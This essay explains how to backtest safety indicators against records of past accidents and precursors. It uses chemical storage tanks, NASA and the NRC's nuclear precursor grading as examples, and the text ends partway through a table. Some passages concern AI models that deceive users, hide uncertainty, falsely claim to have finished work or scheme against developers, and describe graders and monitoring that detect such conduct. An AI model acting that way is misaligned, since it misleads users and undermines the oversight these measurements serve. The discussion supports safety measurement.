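# Testing safety indicators against past accidents and precursors

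## What it means to test a safety indicator on past accidents

A safety indicator is a quantity that operators measure while a hazardous system runs, to learn whether a condition for its safety still holds. Chemical plants have used such indicators for decades, and companies that run large AI models now use them too. Operators hope that the indicator will change while there is still time to prevent an accident. One way to find out whether it would is to run a backtest, which applies the indicator to past data, such as the records of earlier accidents, and compares its alarms with what then happened.

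The idea of a safety indicator is much older than the practice of testing one. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, trace the idea to the American engineer Thomas Rockwell, who in 1959 proposed counting unsafe acts by workers, such as running or standing under suspended loads. Rockwell wanted an indicator to be reliable, quantifiable and easy to understand, but an indicator can meet all three criteria and still show no change before an accident.

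### Indicators, thresholds and assumptions

Storage tanks give a simple example. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), works through the case of a site where ships deliver liquids such as gasoline, methanol and sulphuric acid to two groups of 80 tanks. The site relies on level gauges and warning devices to prevent a tank from overflowing during a delivery, so its safety depends on the statement "the warning devices will work when the level gets too high" being true. That statement is a safety assumption, which is something about a system or its use that must stay true for the argument for the system's safety to hold.

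Managers cannot easily tell whether the assumption is true on a given day, because a failed warning device looks the same as a working one that has not been triggered. But they can track the percentage of scheduled tests of these devices that staff completed on time, which HSE selects as one of the site's indicators.

An indicator also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which HSE calls a "tolerance". HSE wants the management team, rather than the person who does the testing, to decide whether staff must complete every test on schedule or whether some slippage is acceptable. If the managers choose 95%, a month in which staff complete 97% of tests on schedule needs no escalation, but one at 90% goes to senior management. The lower figure gives managers less reason than before to believe that the devices work, though it does not show that any are broken.

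Suppose a company runs a chatbot and assumes that the underlying model rarely deceives users. Its staff cannot read millions of conversations, so they have a second model, a grader, read a sample and flag the replies that look deceptive. They then track the rate of flags. The company might set its threshold at 20 flagged replies per 100,000.

OpenAI measures its models in roughly this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes automated graders that check ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of unwanted output, including deceiving the user about the use of tools, and reports the results per 100,000 turns. OpenAI's 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists concealed uncertainty and false claims of finished work among the behaviours the company tracks. OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it began monitoring all external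 use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools for misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that departs from what its developers and users intend).

In both examples, the number measures the assumption only indirectly. Staff can complete a test on time but do it carelessly. A grader can flag an honest reply or miss a deceptive one. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but warn that the graders may be imperfect. OpenAI notes that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning more of its flags are mistaken.

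### Deriving indicators from assumptions

Industry has mostly looked for general indicators that would work at any plant, such as the maintenance backlog or the number of small leaks. Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, thinks decades of this search have yielded little. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) proposes starting instead from the assumptions of the particular system. Engineers who judge a system safe rely on assumptions about its equipment, operators, managers and surroundings. Some of these are wrong from the beginning, and others become wrong later as staff take shortcuts or the surroundings change. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that such an assumption is "broken or dangerously weak" and that someone must act to prevent an accident.

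Leveson's main example is TCAS, the device on airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and many of their calculations depend on that figure. Traffic density is therefore an obvious indicator to measure, and the calculations need to be redone if it exceeds the assumed limit.

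Assumptions about organisations can also provide indicators. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to its technical requirements. This works only if engineers wait for approval, and they may stop waiting if reviews take too long. Leveson therefore suggests tracking review times.

For every indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. She wants engineers to include any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, even if they think failure is improbable, because such estimates have often been badly wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, sets out a similar specification that also includes how often the signal updates, the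 deadline for a response and who has the authority to resolve the matter.

Work on AI safety seldom connects assumptions to measurements in this way. Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring in operation and to governance decisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. It recommends that an operational safety case state the conditions under which it no longer holds and the events, such as a model update or a jump in capability, that should prompt a reassessment.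 A company that recorded those conditions would have most of what it needs to choose indicators by Leveson's method.

### Why a plausible derivation is not enough

A company can follow the method carefully and still end up with an indicator that does not work. The accident may happen because an assumption that nobody wrote down was false. For example, a tank can overflow because staff sent the delivery to the wrong tank, even though they tested every warning device on time that month. The indicator may also measure something only loosely related to the assumption it is meant to check. HSE calls this "measuring in the wrong place" and gives the example of a company that counts how many employees have completed induction training, when safety depends on their competence in one particular process. Even a well-chosen quantity can have a threshold so lax that it raises no alarm until the accident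 is under way.

Leveson's evidence mostly concerns whether people can carry out the method with reasonable effort. She documented the assumptions behind TCAS without unreasonable effort, but she calls this experience anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluations. She also cites a trial at a drinking water plant, where researchers applied an extension of her approach and identified 43 warning signs. The plant already used six of them, and its managers and staff thought 14 important enough to add to their safety management system. As she describes it, the trial did not establish whether those 14 signs would have appeared before past failures, or how often they would have appeared when nothing was wrong.

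Reviewers of the wider field have found the same gap. Swuste and colleagues found little published empirical research on process safety indicators and judged most of the published ones not "solid" enough. *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (2016), a study of oil and gas construction, reports that no earlier research had validated the predictive power of candidate indicators. The safety centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends tracking safety metrics for an indication of "impending issues", but adds that even leading metrics are "not predictive of the future". Perhaps it means that a metric can reveal weakening defences without forecasting any particular accident. That is reasonable, but someone still has to show that the metric does this.

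Simply collecting more numbers does not help. NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month on the shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and according to Leveson, none of them helped predict the loss.

### Why the test looks to the past

The most direct test of a safety indicator would be to adopt it and see whether accidents follow its alarms. For serious accidents this takes far too long, because a well-run site may operate for decades without one, and it could take a disaster to show that the indicator was useless. Rarity also affected HSE's choice of what to measure at the storage site. It considered counting fires caused by faulty electrical equipment but dropped the idea because such fires should be so rare that the count would be of little benefit.

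Past records let an investigator pool events from many sites and years. They also include many events that did no harm, and the terms for these events require care.

- An accident is an event that causes a loss, such as death, injury or serious damage.
- An incident is an unplanned departure from normal or safe operation, whether or not it does harm.
- A precursor is an event or condition that could have led to an accident had further things gone wrong.
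- A near miss is a precursor in which harm was close and did not occur.

If a technician at the storage site finds a failed level gauge during a routine test, the failure is a precursor. If the gauge fails during a delivery and a worker happens to stop the pump with the liquid at the brim, that is a near miss. Specialists disagree about how broadly to define "precursor". They are interested in precursors because, as the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes, they generally occur much more often than accidents, for which data may be "sparse or nonexistent".

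Some review of indicators happens after accidents anyway. Leveson advises any organisation that has an accident its indicators did not foreshadow to find out why. Perhaps nobody had thought of the right indicator, or somebody had but nobody checked it. With a backtest, an organisation can ask these questions before the next accident, and can also draw on accidents at other organisations.

### The two questions

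Every backtest has to answer two questions. Did the indicator move early enough before accidents? And did it stay quiet otherwise?

An indicator is informative only if it raises alarms more often before accidents than during control periods, which are comparable stretches of operation with no accident. The investigator must therefore score both in the same way. People tend to check only the accidents, and a worthless indicator can pass that half of the test. If the chatbot company had set its threshold at zero flagged replies, the indicator would have been in alarm before every incident in the company's history, but also on nearly every other day. Leveson opens her paper by claiming that there are always warning signs before a major accident, though people may be able to read them only in hindsight. Anyone who studies accidents alone will find this easy to confirm, because a large plant has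 an overdue repair or a faulty gauge in almost any month.

An indicator's lead time is the interval between its alarm and the accident. How much lead time is enough depends on what people have to do after the alarm. If the storage site needs two weeks to test and repair all its warning devices, an alarm the day before an overflow is too late to be useful. A chatbot company that can withdraw a model within an hour could work with a much shorter lead time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that detecting an anomaly in an AI system achieves nothing if the response comes after safe intervention has become impossible.

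A backtest measures the indicator's performance, not how people responded to its alarms. If the percentage of completed tests fell below its threshold three months before an overflow and managers ignored it, the indicator still worked. An investigation should also cover the managers' failure to act, but that failure should not affect the indicator's score.

### The steps of a backtest

The work falls into six steps.

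1. Choose the events. The investigator lists the accidents to test against, adds precursors if there are too few accidents, and selects the control periods. The rule for inclusion should be in place before anyone looks at the indicator, or the list will drift towards cases that suit it.

2. Grade the events. A gauge that failed on an empty tank and a tank that filled to the brim should not count equally. The investigator estimates how close each event came to serious harm.

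3. Reconstruct the readings. For each event and each control period, the investigator works out what the indicator would have shown at the time. At the storage site this means going through old test logs. The chatbot company could run its grader over stored conversations, provided that it kept them. Where the records are gone, no test is possible, however good the indicator may be.

4. Score the alarms. With the threshold fixed, the investigator counts how many accidents had an alarm beforehand (the hit rate, as a share of all accidents) and how many control periods had one although nothing happened (the false-alarm rate), and notes the lead time of each hit.

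5. Guard against hindsight. People who know how a story ended tend to judge the ending more foreseeable than it was, a tendency that psychologists call hindsight bias. A related fault is look-ahead error, the use of information that was not available at the time being tested, such as a test result that staff entered in the log only after the overflow. These precautions come fifth in the list, but the investigator has to plan them from the start, for instance by having someone reconstruct the readings without knowing which periods ended in an accident.

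6. Try the indicator on new events. Thresholds usually need adjusting, and HSE tells companies to expect it. But an investigator who moves a threshold until it catches every accident on the list has shown only that it fits that list. The indicator and its threshold, now fixed, have to face events that played no part in choosing them.

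## The National Academy of Engineering study and the choice of events to test against

An investigator who adds precursors to the list of events must decide which ones to include. Specialists from several industries discussed that decision for *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, the 2004 volume that James Phimister, Vicki Bier and Howard Kunreuther edited for the National Academy of Engineering. The Academy, which advises the US government, began the project in February 2003, the month the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry. People ask after such disasters why nobody heeded the warnings, and the Academy wanted to examine the underlying assumption that people can and should recognise the signals that come before an accident.

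An eight-member committee oversaw the project, which took seven months and centred on a two-day workshop in Washington in July 2003. Participants came from aerospace, aviation, the chemical industry, health care and nuclear power. NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both had long-running precursor programmes, helped pay for the project.

### What counts as a precursor

One of the committee's tasks was to provide a common vocabulary, but it endorsed no single definition of a precursor. Its summary report, *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), deliberately defines precursors broadly, as the "conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". This covers equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as earthquakes. The committee put an organisation's general culture in a separate category because culture can make accidents more likely without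 being a step in any particular one.

Taken literally, this definition would make a backtest pointless, because if only events that led up to an accident count as precursors, an accident follows every precursor by definition. The committee clearly did not intend this, since it also discusses near misses at length. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) avoids the problem by defining a precursor as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients of a more undesirable situation". Corcoran, a nuclear safety consultant, describes an accident roughly as a precursor plus whatever would have made it worse, minus whatever kept it in check. In a near miss, very little separates the two. For example, a steam pipe at the Millstone nuclear plant broke in the mid-1990s but injured nobody because the workers happened to be at lunch.

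By this definition, one accident can also be a precursor of the next. In January 2002 a woman died in a Connecticut operating room after staff gave her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Three days later another woman died in the same room in the same way.

Other contributors defined precursors differently. The workshop's organisers, in *A Note on Definitions* (2004), asked participants to count only events in the chain that leads to an accident. The nuclear regulator also requires a minimum severity, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. The sociologist Ron Westrum took a much broader view, writing to the committee about corporate cultures as precursors. Frosch, in *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure*, used a physics model of how small failures combine into large ones, and concluded that "Any occurrence may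 be an accident precursor." That may be true, but an investigator who counted every occurrence as a precursor would have no control periods left.

Corcoran's definition seems the most useful for a backtest, but it requires someone to imagine an accident before they can recognise its ingredients. Corcoran points out that before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, few reactor engineers would have believed that operators could fail to recognise a relief valve stuck open. They would therefore have had little reason to list earlier stuck valves as precursors to a meltdown. An investigator who lists them today is using knowledge that came from the accident, so the choice of events can introduce look-ahead error into a backtest, as the readings can. It is safer to use a rule that someone could have applied at the time, such as "every relief valve that failed to close", and to include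 all the cases that did not lead to an accident.

### Setting the reporting threshold

Whatever the definition, an organisation has to decide how serious an event must be before staff report it. This reporting threshold is separate from the threshold at which an indicator raises an alarm.

A low reporting threshold produces many reports. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, accepts reports of any safety-related event and even ideas for improvement. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a system like this can overwhelm its analysts with false alarms, and that staff may come to think it has little value. With a high threshold, analysts have fewer reports to read but may never hear of an important event, especially if it is of a kind nobody anticipated. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, gives the example of a near miss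 over New York's La Guardia Airport that air traffic controllers did not report because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. The committee suggested that even strict systems may need a way to report severe events of an unexpected kind.

The same choice can decide the result of a backtest, as an invented example shows. Suppose the owner of the storage site has records from several similar sites, covering 500 months in all. The indicator is still the percentage of warning-device tests that staff completed on time. It raises an alarm for a given month if the previous month's figure was below 95%, which happens 100 times. The records contain three kinds of event, with never more than one event in a month:

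- 4 near-overflows, of which 3 came after an alarm
- 16 warning devices that failed during a delivery, of which 9 came after an alarm
- 180 minor faults, such as dripping hose couplings, of which 36 came after an alarm

The listed events stand in for accidents, and months without one serve as control periods.

| Events on the list | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-overflows only | 3 of 4 (75%) | 97 of 496 (20%) |
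| Near-overflows and failed devices | 12 of 20 (60%) | 88 of 480 (18%) |
| All events | 48 of 200 (24%) | 52 of 300 (17%) |

With the longest list, the indicator looks nearly worthless because dripping couplings far outnumber the other events and have nothing to do with late tests of warning devices. The shortest list gives the highest hit rate, but that rate depends on only four events and would have been 50% if one of the hits had been a miss. The shortest list also treats the nine alarms before device failures as false, although the assumption that the devices would work was untrue in those months.

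The middle list is the best test of this indicator because every event on it is relevant to the assumption the indicator is meant to check. But the investigator should not take 60% as the share of all overflows the indicator would catch, since some overflows will not involve the warning devices.

Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a study of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles that she and her student Paul Fischbeck delivered to NASA in 1990. They estimated that tile failures would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights. One precursor they used was weakly bonded tiles, which technicians sometimes found during maintenance. NASA apparently thought the risk estimate was too high, and a contractor redid the analysis using the number of tiles lost in flight. Only one had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to one in 3,000. After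 two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about one in 1,000.

Paté-Cornell thinks the contractor chose the wrong precursor, because lost tiles were too few to support an estimate and weak bonds show up before a tile is lost. The rebound supports her first point, since an estimate that triples after two events was not very stable, but it does not show that one in 1,000 was correct. The loss of Columbia did not test that estimate directly either, because debris seems to have first struck the reinforced carbon on the edge of the left wing, a material Paté-Cornell says she had generally not studied.

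A precursor can also be too common to be useful as a simple alarm. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with available photographs. An alarm triggered by every strike would have sounded on about four in five of those flights, nearly all of which landed safely. To learn from the strikes, an investigator would need to grade them by how close each came to piercing the heat shield.

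### Where records are made and lost

A backtest depends on records that other people kept for other purposes. Before an event can appear in those records, someone has to detect it, report it and judge it important enough to record. Someone may then act on it and share it with others. Information can go missing at every stage.

Automatic detection produces the most consistent counts. By 1986 the US Federal Aviation Administration had a computer system in its air traffic control centres that recorded when aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed. Tamuz considers such counts more reliable than those from voluntary reports, but less informative about why things went wrong. They also cover only the kinds of event that the system's designers thought to include.

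Many more events go unrecorded when people have to make the report themselves. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, studied a Dutch chemical plant with a well-regarded reporting system. Its 200 employees and some contractors were guaranteed freedom from punishment and filed about two reports a day, yet very few of the reports in a sample of 50 described the writer's own mistakes. The researchers asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days of every error they made and recovered from. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 errors and said they would have reported only three of them to the plant's system.

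The operators gave reasons such as that there was nothing to learn or that they had corrected the mistake themselves. None cited fear or shame. They also judged that the errors could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents normally reported at the plant. The study covers one shift at one plant, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. But if an indicator had raised an alarm before one of the 30 other errors, a backtest using the plant's database would probably have counted that alarm as false.

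Some precursors are never written down. The National Academy of Engineering committee noted that a written record of a known problem can increase a company's liability after an accident, and that some organisations may therefore rely on word of mouth.

Reporting habits also change over time. *The Opportunity of Precursors* (Bagian, 2004) says reports at the VA rose 30-fold after it made clear which acts could lead to punishment. Close calls went from 0.05% of reports under the VA's old system to 95% under the new one. An investigator who compared the two periods might think the hospitals had suddenly become dangerous. *Flirting with Disaster* (2005), an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by the editors of the 2004 volume, explains that when equipment automatically records every train that passes a red signal, a rise in the count means the railway has become less safe, but a rise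 in voluntary reports may only mean staff have become more watchful. Investigators should therefore take accident cases and control periods from years with the same reporting rules.

Organisations then rank the reports and discard many of them. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation was receiving about 2,900 reports a month in the early 2000s and had the resources to log only 15 to 20% of them. Ranking by frequency is particularly risky. The VA once received a single report of a patient pinned to an MRI scanner by "sandbags", which manufacturers sometimes fill with magnetic particles instead of sand. The database held no earlier reports of this kind, but staff who visited hospitals found that similar problems were common. If an organisation keeps the reports it rejects, with the date and the reason, a later investigator can at least try a different ranking rule.

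Acting on a report creates a different problem, because a successful response removes the evidence that the warning was right. Paté-Cornell's students found that rare maintenance errors sometimes caused the flaps and slats on an airliner's wing to drop on one side during flight. No accident had resulted, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure. If no such accident ever happens, nobody will know whether the change prevented one. A simple backtest would count an alarm that led to such a fix as false because no accident followed. The investigator needs a record of what people did after each alarm and whether they found a real fault.

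Sharing event reports lets investigators pool rare events from many operators and can also prevent accidents. About a year and a half before Three Mile Island, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio briefly misread a similar stuck valve. They documented the event but told nobody outside the plant. However, organisations often remove names before sharing reports. NASA's aviation reporting system removes the name of the airline, which encourages pilots to report but prevents anyone from matching an event with that airline's indicators. A trusted third party could do the matching first and remove the names afterwards.

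### What the study established

The National Academy of Engineering committee published 11 findings, each with a recommendation. The first is that collecting and analysing precursors, and then correcting the problems, "can improve reliability and safety". The committee had reasonable evidence for this. Airlines that routinely analysed flight data had discovered hazards and responded with better training, revised procedures and equipment repairs. Hospitals had sharply reduced harm from drugs by using software that checks prescriptions and, for instance, warns a doctor who orders penicillin for a patient allergic to it. But that software intercepts a particular error as it happens, so its success does not show that a count of such errors would predict how many patients will be harmed.

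The US Navy lost about 54 aircraft per 100,000 flying hours in 1950 and about two in 1996, a drop Bagian credits to a proactive and systematic approach to safety. That approach may well have helped, but aircraft and training also changed a great deal in that time, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the drop it caused.

Most of the recommendations are sensible advice that the committee did not test. It told organisations to define precursors in terms that staff understand, encourage honest reporting and connect their precursor programmes to their existing hazard assessments. It also wanted companies to share more information and government agencies to fund research. The committee acknowledged that it knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis of precursor programmes, though it "firmly believes" that they are often cost-effective. It blamed some of the remaining uncertainty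 on "insufficient scientific evaluations".

The volume contains no backtest or other direct evidence that precursor programmes predict accidents. The committee was asked in part to document successes, which is a poor way to find programmes that failed. Most of the historical cases start with an accident and work backwards. Corcoran, for example, lists 18 precursors to the corrosion that workers discovered at Davis-Besse in 2002, two of which he says were "not knowable directly", but does not ask how many healthy plants had similar precursors. His conclusion that accidents without precursors are rare has the same weakness as Leveson's similar claim.

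Later research gives particular reason to doubt the broadest kind of precursor, an organisation's safety culture. Boskeljon-Horst, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Air Force, reports little empirical evidence that safety culture assessments predict how prone an organisation is to accidents. She cites Antonsen, who compared one such assessment with the findings of a later investigation into a critical incident and found an inverse relationship.

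### NASA's precursor handbook

NASA published its own *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* in December 2011. Analysts following the process in NASA (2011) treat anomalies as candidate precursors. They consider what each one implies for system safety and what it might lead to in other circumstances, then pick out those that could signal something worse. For instance, a valve that sticks harmlessly on the ground might matter a great deal during ascent. The handbook also includes a tool for grading anomalies, guidance on tracking trends and a risk index for anomalous conditions.

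*An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* explains that engineers often build risk models from historical or generic failure statistics, whereas anomalies reveal how a particular system actually fails. If the anomalies disagree with the statistics, the risk may be greater than anyone believed. This is close to Leveson's view of indicators, because a risk model contains assumptions and an anomaly can show that one of them is wrong.

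Such a process is especially useful for a backtest if engineers grade each anomaly soon after it occurs, before they know what will follow. A later investigator can then use their grades unchanged, but would still have to compare them with the failures that came afterwards, since even careful engineers can misjudge which anomalies matter.

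## How the US nuclear regulator grades precursors by probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began grading precursors numerically three decades before NASA published its handbook. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimate how likely a reported event was to end in damage to the reactor's core, which holds the fuel. An investigator running a backtest can use these estimates to decide how much weight to give each past event.

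### Why the programme began

In 1975 the NRC completed the Reactor Safety Study, the first attempt to calculate the risk of a serious accident at commercial nuclear plants. Its analysts listed sequences of failures that could damage a core and estimated the probability of each. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, a review group, recommended that the NRC apply the same analysis to real precursors as they occurred. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) attributes this recommendation partly to doubt about whether the study had listed all the important sequences.

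The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. Sattison (2004) recalls in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that people wanted to know how close other events had come to core damage.

The earlier stuck-valve event at Davis-Besse began in almost the same way. On 24 September 1977 the plant was running at about 9% power when a false signal cut the water supply to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The water around the core heated and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a data sheet on the event, records that the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Within six minutes the pressure had fallen so far that the water was at its boiling point. The level gauge still rose to its maximum,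 so the reactor appeared to have plenty of water even as it was losing water.

The operators took about 25 minutes to realise what had happened and close a second valve, which stopped the leak. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. At Three Mile Island the operators closed the second valve too late.

The NRC had Davis-Besse's report of the event, dated 7 October 1977, but it had no programme for working out how close such events had come to a meltdown.

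### From a plant's report to a probability

The programme starts with the reports that federal law requires plants to file after events such as a safety system failure. Every plant has permanent on-site inspectors and penalties are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". Few of the voluntary systems described above could match that level of reporting.

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of power from the grid or the failure of a safety system. They can also keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. They drop about 85% of the reports at this stage, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). An NRC analyst reviews the rest and can often rule an event out with a quick calculation based on pessimistic assumptions.

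The remaining events need a detailed analysis with a risk model of the plant. The model starts from a fault, such as a loss of grid power, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Each branch has a probability, and some paths end in core damage. The NRC has 67 of these models, which cover all operating US plants. Coyne explains that they use industry-average failure data and that staff compare them with the plant owners' own models where possible.

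The analyst changes the model to match the event. *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, an NRC conference paper, explains that for equipment that failed, the analyst replaces the usual failure probability with the probability that the crew could not have restored it in time. Other equipment keeps its usual failure probability. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment if the event qualifies as a precursor.

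The calculation depends on the type of event. If something upset the plant, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of grid power, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage, given the upset and the failures that occurred)

If equipment was broken but nothing upset the plant, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability over the time the equipment was unavailable:

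ΔCDP = P(core damage in that time with the equipment broken) − P(core damage in the same time with it working)

Suppose the modeled frequency of core damage is 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year when a backup pump works and 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year when it doesn't. If the pump was broken for three months, this adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.25, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, to the probability of core damage. When an event involves both an upset and broken equipment, the analyst calculates a figure for each and uses the higher one.

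Analysts may learn only later how long equipment was broken. The NRC gives the example of an emergency generator that fails its monthly test and turns out to have been unusable since the previous test. If the plant's other emergency generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had no working emergency generator for those five days, though nobody knew it. A backtest can use this discovery to grade the event, but including it in an indicator's reading for those days would be a look-ahead error.

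The programme uses three main levels:

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Chance of core damage | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| 10⁻⁴ or more | 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| 10⁻³ or more | 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

For an upset, the NRC raises the lowest level's threshold above 10⁻⁶ if a standard fault at that plant (a lasting loss of the normal means of removing heat) would itself score higher. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused an emergency shutdown. Analysts calculated a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶, but Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the event did not count as a precursor. A loss of grid power at the South Texas plant that July did count, although its probability was lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁶. The probabilities are therefore a better basis for comparing plants than the labels.

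### An invented loss of power

A reactor needs electricity to cool its core even after it shuts down. Suppose a storm cuts off the grid at a plant with two emergency generators, and both start normally. The analyst asks how likely it was that both would fail and the crew would be unable to restore power in time. The model contains these figures:

- Each generator fails on its own with probability 0.03.
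- Both fail together from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, with probability 0.001.
- The crew fails to restore power in time with probability 0.1.

The probability that both generators fail separately is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. Adding 0.001 for the shared cause gives 0.0019, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.00019, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. This result makes the storm an important precursor even though all the emergency equipment worked. The shared cause accounts for more than half of the result.

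If one generator had failed from a fault that could not have affected the other, core damage would require only that the second generator fail (a probability of about 0.031, including the shared cause) and that power not be restored. The probability of core damage would then be 3.1 × 10⁻³, about 16 times higher, and the storm would be a significant precursor.

### What a high grade does not predict

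The programme has also graded events from before it existed, including the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which scored 10⁻³, the minimum for a significant precursor. The NRC lists 15 significant precursors from 1977 and 1978, and 11 of them scored higher than Davis-Besse. The highest score was 0.3, for an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California that left the steam generators dry. Three Mile Island is also on the list, at 6 × 10⁻³, for an event in April 1978 that involved different valves from those in the accident.

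So even with these grades in 1978, the NRC would have had little reason to put the stuck valve at Davis-Besse first. A grade is an estimate of how close one event came to core damage. It does not include how often similar events are likely to recur, or whether the next crew will respond as well. Sattison thinks an ideal programme would also rank types of precursor by how often they occur, and regrets that the urgency after Three Mile Island drew attention away from this.

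### Results for 2024 and the preceding decade

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The first screening removed 141 of them, and analysis found that nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor, a generator failure at Waterford, was identified from an inspection finding. The plant had filed no report on it, so relying on reports alone would have missed it, even under a strict reporting law.

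Six of the ten precursors involved problems with emergency generators or their supporting equipment. Two of the six were the same fault at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC counted once for each of the plant's two reactors. A backtest that treated them as independent would credit an indicator twice for the same success.

The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. It found no overall trend within the decade. The p-value was 0.6, meaning that if the underlying rate had been constant, chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 60% of the time. The NRC takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that plants are managing risk effectively and that its own oversight works.

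That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it because there were only about seven precursors a year. Even an increase of almost a third, from 32 precursors in the first five years to 42 in the next five, would not be statistically significant (a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.25). Precursors involving generator failures rose recently to 16 in three years, matching the record set from 1990 to 1992. The NRC found no significant trend in these either, but it drew attention to the increase.

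A count also doesn't show how much the events differ in risk. Two of the decade's 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk from precursors. An indicator that caught only the other 72 would have a hit rate of 97% but would miss most of the risk. A backtest on these events should report both the hit rate and the share of the total risk that the indicator caught.

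The precursor record has also influenced how closely the NRC inspects reactors. In March 2026 the agency voted to scale back its inspection programme. Together with earlier and proposed changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), which gives improved industry performance as one reason. The evidence the agency reviewed included precursor events, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

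The cut in inspection hours may make later precursor counts harder to interpret, because the count could fall without any improvement in safety. Inspectors' findings accounted for about half of the decade's precursors. Analysts would have learned of many of these events from the plants' reports anyway, but not of ones like the generator failure at Waterford.

### Estimating how often accidents happen

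Precursor grades can also help estimate the frequency of accidents. The simplest method is to add up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divide by the total reactor-years of operation. If the precursors from 1,000 reactor-years (for example, 100 reactors running for ten years) have probabilities that add up to 0.05, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per reactor-year.

The programme's first study, published in 1982, found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 × 10⁻³ cases of severe core damage per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one about every four years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the estimate was 30 times too high.

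An NRC letter (1983) explains part of the difference. The institute's analysts had added operating time up to 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which was bound to lower the estimate. They also allowed for the expected benefit of repairs made after Three Mile Island, which is reasonable in a forecast but doesn't show that the risk in the 1970s was lower. Their complaint that the study's simple models did not adequately reflect actual equipment was fairer, since Sattison acknowledges that the early models were crude.

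Even with a perfect model, adding up the probabilities gives too high an answer, as Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show. A simpler version of the storm example illustrates why. Suppose that plants lose grid power 10,000 times, that each of two generators fails independently with probability 0.03, and that the core is damaged whenever both fail. The expected results are:

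| Outcome | Events | Probability assigned to each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators start | 9,409 | 0.0009 | 8.5 |
| One generator fails | 582 | 0.03 | 17.5 |
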